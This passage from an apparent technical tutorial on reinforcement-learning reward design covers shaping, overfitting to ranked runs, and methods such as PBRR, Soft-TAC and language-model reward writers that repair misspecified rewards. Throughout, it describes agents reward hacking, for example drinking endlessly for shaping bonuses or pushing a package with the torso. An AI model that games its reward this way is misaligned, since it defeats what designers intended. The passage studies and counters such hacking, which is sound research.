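An agent that stands at the water gets a bonus each time it quenches its thirst but loses the bonus when it next becomes thirsty, so drinking forever earns almost nothing. By contrast, the penalty in [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] makes every thirsty step worse for a hungry agent and so rewards staying at the water. The shaping has one small flaw because runs stop at 200 steps. An agent that is not thirsty when a run ends keeps about 0.07 of discounted return, half the value of a non-hungry step at that point.

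According to the lecture, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of each action's value. It can change what an agent tries first without changing which policy is optimal. The lecture also warns that designers often overlook the method's assumptions. Another option is to fade the shaping out during training.

Keeping the two functions separate also makes problems easier to see, because the designer can plot the return with and without shaping during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return falls, the agent is collecting the extra rewards at the expense of the task. According to Knox, eight of the driving papers reviewed in detail used shaping. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and none described it separately from the true reward or used a recognised safe method. Three measured performance by total reward, so some of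 the progress they reported could have come from the shaping.

### Overfitting to the evaluation runs

Designers who judge a reward function against ranked runs instead of one trained agent can still overfit it if the set of runs is small, and the risk grows quickly with the number of weights. Suppose someone labels 15 pairs of runs by tossing a coin. If the eight Lunar Lander features vary independently between runs, there is about a 60% chance that some choice of weights matches all 15 labels. In Hungry-Thirsty, adding a constant to all four rewards changes no ranking, so only three numbers are free to vary and the chance falls to about 0.6%. A perfect score on 15 pairs is therefore fairly strong evidence for a four-number function but weak evidence for an eight-weight one.

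For this reason, the designer sets some runs aside. The designer should split the sample by run rather than by pair, because pairs share runs. Halving the twelve-run sample would leave only 15 pairs in each half, with few in any band, so a designer who plans to revise by band needs a larger sample from the start.

The set-aside runs also become a less reliable test with repeated use. A designer who checks 40 versions of a reward function against them and keeps the best has tuned the function to those runs too. It is better to edit several times using the first half of the runs and check the set-aside half only occasionally. Once the designer has used the set-aside half often, new runs should replace it. Some of these should come from agents trained with a different algorithm, so that the check also covers behaviour the original algorithm never produced.

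## Repairing and rewriting reward functions automatically

Participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights dozens of times, even with a TAC score to guide them. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 automate part of this work. Two of them, Preference-Based Reward Repair and Soft-TAC, fit a reward function to preferences. The other two, the Reward Design Agent and a system for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, use language models to write the reward code. All four often trained better agents than their baselines did, but much of the feedback came from simulations or other models instead of people. They also seem better suited to finding poor behaviour that outranks acceptable behaviour than to finding ranking errors among poor trajectories.

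### A correction added to the designed reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the designer's reward function and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = designed reward + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a neural network that outputs a correction for each transition from state s to state s′ under action a. The correction starts at zero everywhere. A reward function that is wrong about only a few transitions can still produce a terrible policy, so a small correction may be enough.

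PBRR also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record runs from that policy and from the reference policy.
3. Pair every run of one policy with every run of the other, and ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons collected so far.

If the trained policy hacks the reward, its runs will look worse than the reference runs despite having higher returns.

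A preference shows that the order of two runs is wrong, but not which run has the wrong return. Raising the preferred run and lowering the other would both correct the order. PBRR's loss function favours lowering:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which is large when the repaired reward gives the preferred run a much lower return.
- L⁺ applies to pairs that the designed reward already ranks correctly. It penalises the squared correction to both runs.
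- L⁻ applies to pairs that the designed reward misranks. It penalises the squared correction to the preferred run only.

The loss therefore favours leaving correctly ranked pairs alone and correcting misranked pairs by lowering the worse run's reward. This suits reward functions that reward bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the most common cause of reward hacking. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so strong evidence can still override this preference.

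### One misranked pair

The drinking and commuting runs described earlier, with designed returns of 36.6 and 4.6, show how the loss works. Suppose the trained policy produced the drinking run, the reference policy produced the commuting run, and the stakeholder prefers the commuting run.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference has a 95% probability if the repaired reward makes the commuting run's return 3 higher than the other run's. It is currently 32 lower, so the corrections to the two returns must differ by 35. The table compares three ways to achieve this.

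| Correction | Commuting run | Drinking run | L_pref | L⁻ before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Raise the commuting run | +35 | 0 | 0.05 | 1,225 |
| Change both equally | +17.5 | −17.5 | 0.05 | 306 |
| Lower the drinking run | 0 | −35 | 0.05 | 0 |

All three corrections fit the preference equally well, but only lowering the drinking run avoids the penalty.

The network has to spread the −35 over individual transitions. It could subtract about 0.19 each time the agent drinks without being thirsty, which happens on about 182 steps of the drinking run and few, if any, of the commuting run. It cannot just lower the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because that would also lower the return of the commuting run, which has 100 such steps.

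That correction might leave a loophole. An agent could wait at the water, drink only when thirsty and still get a return of 36.6. If the next policy does this, the next round compares its runs with the reference runs and extends the correction to cover waiting as well. This is why PBRR trains a new policy after each correction.

### Results in four environments

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks from Pan and colleagues' work and the work that followed it. They compared it with methods that learned a reward function from scratch, learned a correction in other ways, or kept the agent close to the reference policy.

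After two rounds, PBRR's agents performed much better than every other method's agents in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, PBRR matched the best alternative, which learned a reward function from scratch. PBRR's agents eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

The original results used only three random seeds. The researchers later ran six more for PBRR and its four main competing methods, although they had to stop these runs earlier in every task except the tomato task. At each round, they dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the other five. PBRR was significantly better than every competing method in at least one round of each task except traffic, and none was significantly better than PBRR after the first comparisons. A significant difference in one round is weak evidence when a task has many rounds, but the average results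 also favoured PBRR.

The choice of which runs to compare mattered. One rival method also learned a correction, but it compared runs of the current policy with one another. In the tomato task, that policy went straight to the sprinkler and watered a few tomatoes on the way. Runs that watered more of these tomatoes were preferred, so the correction raised the reward along that route. This gave the agent even more incentive to stay on the route, and it never learned to water the remaining tomatoes.

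Changing the loss also hurt performance. With only L_pref, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. In the tomato task, the reference policy watered three tomatoes, and the agent learned to water those three and stopped looking for others. Removing L⁺ alone hurt performance most in the pandemic task, and removing L⁻ alone hurt it most in the insulin task. Neither change made much difference in the other two tasks.

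### Simulated labels and longer training

The researchers simulated the preference labels instead of asking people to compare runs. For each pair, they calculated the true returns and drew the preferred run at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They used complete runs in most tasks because people don't seem to judge short segments by their summed rewards. The labels were probably almost always correct in the early rounds, when the hacked and reference runs had very different true returns. In the tomato task, PBRR still worked with slightly noisier labels but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct label to 75%.

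Collecting real labels would also take a lot of time. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At 30 seconds each, 361 comparisons take three hours and 6,241 take 52 hours. However, the pandemic comparisons involve only 158 runs, which a person could rank with about a thousand comparisons.

The researchers also chose the network's size and training settings using runs from a policy trained on the true reward. A designer would not have such a policy, so PBRR may work less well in practice.

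To test whether the repairs last, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. These policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. With longer training, performance improved in the pandemic task and held up in the traffic task, but eventually declined in the insulin task, probably because the policies developed behaviour that had not appeared in any comparison. The researchers recommend training for no longer than during the repair. A designer who needs longer training could collect another round of comparisons afterwards.

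### What the comparisons can miss

PBRR can stop improving once the agent is better than the reference policy. The researchers construct an environment with four outcomes where this happens. In driving terms, suppose the designed reward ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a crash, a jerky drive, a smooth drive and a parked car, and the reference policy keeps the car parked.

In the first round, the stakeholder prefers the parked car to the crash, and PBRR lowers the crash's reward. The agent then learns to drive jerkily. In the next round, the stakeholder prefers the jerky drive to the parked car, and the reward function already ranks them that way. Nothing in the data shows that a smooth drive would be better, so the reward function's error in comparing the smooth and jerky drives, both good outcomes, remains.

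The researchers prove that if training no longer changes the policy from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences based on regret, comparisons of all possible runs of both policies, and a correction that fits every comparison. Such a policy is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it may be far from the best one. A variant of PBRR with additional exploration has a stronger guarantee under other assumptions, but the experiments did not use it.

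Errors between two poor runs are also easy to miss if the reference policy is reasonably good. The researchers tested a version that used half of the comparisons for pairs of runs from the current policy, most of which are probably poor in early rounds. It performed worse early on in the tomato and pandemic tasks and later on in the insulin task, but it eventually overtook the standard version in the pandemic task. Comparing poor runs with each other may be useful, but less so at the start, when more serious errors remain.

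PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with the usual ones. Many of that policy's runs were presumably poor, so the comparisons could have included cases where the reward misranked two kinds of poor behaviour. PBRR still needed a designed reward with some useful information. It did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when the researchers replaced that reward with a random neural network.

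### Turning TAC into a loss function

TAC cannot guide gradient-based training directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order and the score unchanged. Muslimani and colleagues, who ran the Lunar Lander study, replace the count of pairs with a smooth function called Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × [G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

The label y is 1 if the person prefers τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If α is very large, each pair contributes almost 1 when the order is right and almost −1 when it is wrong, so Soft-TAC approaches ordinary TAC without ties. The training loss is 1 minus Soft-TAC.

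Soft-TAC also has a guarantee of robustness to wrong labels. In the limit of infinite α, a pair adds 0 to the loss if the reward function agrees with its label and 2 if it disagrees. If the label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is 2η for ranking the pair correctly and 2(1 − η) for ranking it incorrectly, so correct ranking has the lower expected loss whenever η is below one half. In that case, if some reward function can fit all the correct labels, the best reward function is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones.

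The guarantee does not cover mistakes that most people share, such as preferring a car that is about to hit a wall because it hasn't crashed yet. It also applies to the expected loss over all possible data, not to a small sample with one label per pair. Muslimani and colleagues prove it only for infinite α but set α to 1 in their experiments.

### Pairs that are confidently wrong

For one pair, the gradient of Soft-TAC with respect to the difference in return has size

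α × [1 − tanh²(α × difference)]

The table compares this with the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss (the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier), using α = 1 for both. A negative difference means that the reward function ranks the pair in the opposite order from the label.

| Preferred run's return minus the other's | Soft-TAC gradient | Cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −32 | Below 10⁻²⁷ | 1.00 |
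| −3 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Soft-TAC is influenced mostly by close pairs and hardly at all by pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong, which helps if the label is the problem. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, five items have feature values from 0 to 4, and the reward is the feature value times a single weight. Four labels correctly favour the larger value, and a fifth wrongly favours 2 over 4. The wrong label's influence fades under Soft-TAC, and the weight reaches about 2.3. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label keeps pulling the weight down until the opposing gradients balance at about 0.5.

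However, both weights rank the five items correctly, because any positive weight does. The size of a learned weight changes the ranking only if the reward function has other terms that stay fixed.

A gradient near zero is a problem if the reward function is wrong. The designed reward misranks the drinking and commuting pair, in the first row of the table, by 32. If training started from that reward function, Soft-TAC would barely change the pair's return difference, while PBRR, which includes the cross-entropy loss, would correct the ranking. Return differences this large are common because returns sum rewards over hundreds of steps.

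Muslimani and colleagues start from random weights instead, although these can also rank pairs badly wrong. A smaller α would also help. Setting α = 0.05 raises the bracketed term for the drinking and commuting pair from almost zero to 0.15. After training, a designer could list the pairs with the largest errors and ask the stakeholder about them again, because the gradient alone does not show whether the label or the reward function is wrong.

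### Soft-TAC in games and robot control

Muslimani and colleagues first compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, using real people's preferences. The two robots were Reacher, an arm that should touch a target, and Hopper, which has one leg and should hop forward.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Environment's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, success rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
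| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC had the higher average in all three tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In Reacher and Hopper, both methods did far worse than training on the environment's own reward. In Lunar Lander, the learned weights did significantly better than those participants chose by hand without TAC, and about as well as those they chose by hand with it.

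The clearest difference came from a solo driving task in *Gran Turismo 7*. The reward function had many terms, but the researchers learned only the weight for progress along the track, using 1,429 labels that favoured the run with the shorter lap time. Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0, compared with 0.5 under cross-entropy and 1.0 in the default reward. Soft-TAC agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap and failed to finish a lap with about one of the 552 cars. The figures were 277.7 seconds and 11 cars with cross-entropy, and 276.0 seconds and 5 cars with the default reward.

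According to Muslimani and colleagues, cross-entropy kept the weight low because a group of misranked pairs counteracted the rest, while Soft-TAC ignored that group. The labels came from lap times, so they were not careless mistakes. The pairs were probably misranked because a single adjustable weight could not fit every pair. Ignoring them produced faster agents here, but it might not have done so if they had shown a dangerous fault.

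In races against other cars, the researchers learned weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 comparisons of aggressive and timid driving. The aggressive agents had significantly more collisions and left the track more often than the timid ones, so the learned rewards reflected different preferences.

### Revising reward code from videos

PBRR and Soft-TAC learn numbers, but a reward function may also lack a necessary term. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which can add one. RDA writes and revises reward code using GPT-5, which can read images as well as text.

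RDA divides a written instruction into subtasks. GPT-5 writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum with a term for every subtask, and RDA trains a policy on each one. GPT-5 uses videos of the trained policies to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and code. The researchers ran five rounds of this process.

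In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the robot delivered the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5 and noted the weak contact. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward.

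Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, an earlier system that also has a language model write reward code but revises it using only numerical statistics. They measured success with each benchmark's own test, and measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the trained agent matched the instruction.

| Reward function | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success |
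|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly higher than RDA |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

RDA improved on Eureka mainly in how the humanoid carried out its tasks rather than in how often it succeeded. Eureka's policy, for example, delivered the package by throwing it. On the package task and a difficult plug-insertion task, adding video analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing tasks into subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84 but increased success from 0.83 to 1.00.

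The alignment scores may favour RDA. One OpenAI model selected RDA's reward functions by evaluating videos, and another judged the final videos against the same instruction. Eureka had no similar video-based selection to bring its results closer to the second model's judgments, and people did not check the scores.

Averaging the subtask scores can also select the wrong reward function. The package task has seven subtasks. A policy that does six perfectly but never delivers the package averages 6/7, or about 0.86, and would rank above a policy that delivers it and scores 0.8 on every subtask. A designer could prevent this by requiring success on the final subtask before comparing averages.

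Lee and colleagues also found that rewards for early subtasks could interfere with later subtasks. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

### Reward code for a racing game

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use comparisons between agents instead of subtask scores. In their main experiment, the instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions in each round. The system calculated each function's TAC on comparisons from earlier rounds and trained agents on only the five with the highest scores. GPT-4.1 then chose a winner by comparing all ten pairs of agents, using videos and driving data. A person watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

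The goal was to match GT Sophy, a racing agent that outperforms top human players and uses a reward function experts refined over a long time. The researchers repeated the four-round process ten times. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
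| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A person's comments made the largest difference to validity. They took little of the person's time, but training the agents took a lot of computing. GT Sophy's usual training takes about ten days. Training five agents for a fifth of that time in each of four rounds would take one computer about 40 days.

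Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 as a judge. Ten people familiar with the game compared some of the same pairs and agreed with one another 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time when given video and driving data, but only 63% when given video alone. RDA also used GPT-4.1 to score alignment from videos. Robot tasks may be easier to judge than races, but the 63% agreement is a reason to have people check RDA's scores.

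### How many comparisons TAC needed

TAC could save much of the computation if it identified bad reward functions before training. Ma and colleagues tested this with 400 of GPT-4.1's comparisons. They calculated each reward function's TAC from a sample of comparisons, then checked whether GPT-4.1 preferred the agent trained on the function with the higher TAC in each pair. TAC was clearly better than chance only with samples of about 100 comparisons or more.

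The system collected ten comparisons per round, so it had at most 30 when it filtered the final set of reward functions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. Even the figure of 100 may be optimistic, because the 400 comparisons used to test the predictions included those used to calculate TAC.

Random variation is part of the reason for this requirement. If a reward function agrees with 60% of all comparisons, its TAC on ten independent comparisons averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. With 100 comparisons, the standard deviation falls to about 0.10. Comparisons that share agents provide less information, so the real variation is probably larger.

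The twelve ranked Hungry-Thirsty runs seemed to do much better, but they formed 66 pairs with exact labels, and the reward functions differed widely. GPT-4o's reward functions were much alike. When the researchers adjusted the functions' weights to match one of the best, the correlation with it was nearly 1, so the functions seem to have differed mainly in their weights. Ma and colleagues suggest tuning the weights better to improve the system. A designer could let a language model choose the terms and then use Soft-TAC to set the weights.

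### Which errors each method can find

The four methods examine different trajectories and need different feedback. The table describes them as their developers tested them.

| Method | Trajectories it examines | Cost of feedback | What the feedback must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Runs from the current policy paired with reference runs | 361 to 6,241 comparisons and one trained policy per round | Preferences that follow true returns, with some noise |
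| Soft-TAC | Any pairs in a fixed data set | 118 to 1,429 comparisons for the racing and lander tasks; no training of agents until the reward is ready | Each label more likely right than wrong |
| RDA | Videos of every newly trained policy | No human labels; 20 to 40 trained policies per task | A model's scores that match what the person meant |
| Gran Turismo system | Pairs of newly trained agents | Ten model comparisons, one person's comments and five trained agents per round | A model's preferences that are close to people's |

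Soft-TAC can find errors confined to poor behaviour if the data include pairs of poor runs. The Lunar Lander data included some pairs of failed landings. But Soft-TAC never trains an agent to look for new faults, so it can't correct a kind of reward hacking absent from the data. It would also give little weight to a pair of poor runs that the reward function ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin.

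RDA can distinguish between failures because a robot that reaches the package but doesn't push it scores higher than one that falls over immediately. But it never checks whether the reward function gives the better failure a higher return, so GPT-5 has to infer such errors from the videos and the records of each reward term. The Gran Turismo system makes this check through TAC, and its briefly trained agents probably include many poor ones. With so few comparisons, it is unlikely to detect an error that affects only some of them.

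PBRR searches most directly for poor runs that outrank better ones, which is usually the error to correct first. To find errors among poor runs, a designer could add a second, weaker reference policy and report its comparisons separately. A Hungry-Thirsty experiment could test whether this helps. The designer could start with the task metric, add a thirst penalty just large enough to misorder poor runs, and count the comparisons each method needs to remove it. Training agents before and after the repair would also show whether removing the penalty improves learning, since a small thirst penalty sometimes helps an agent early in training.
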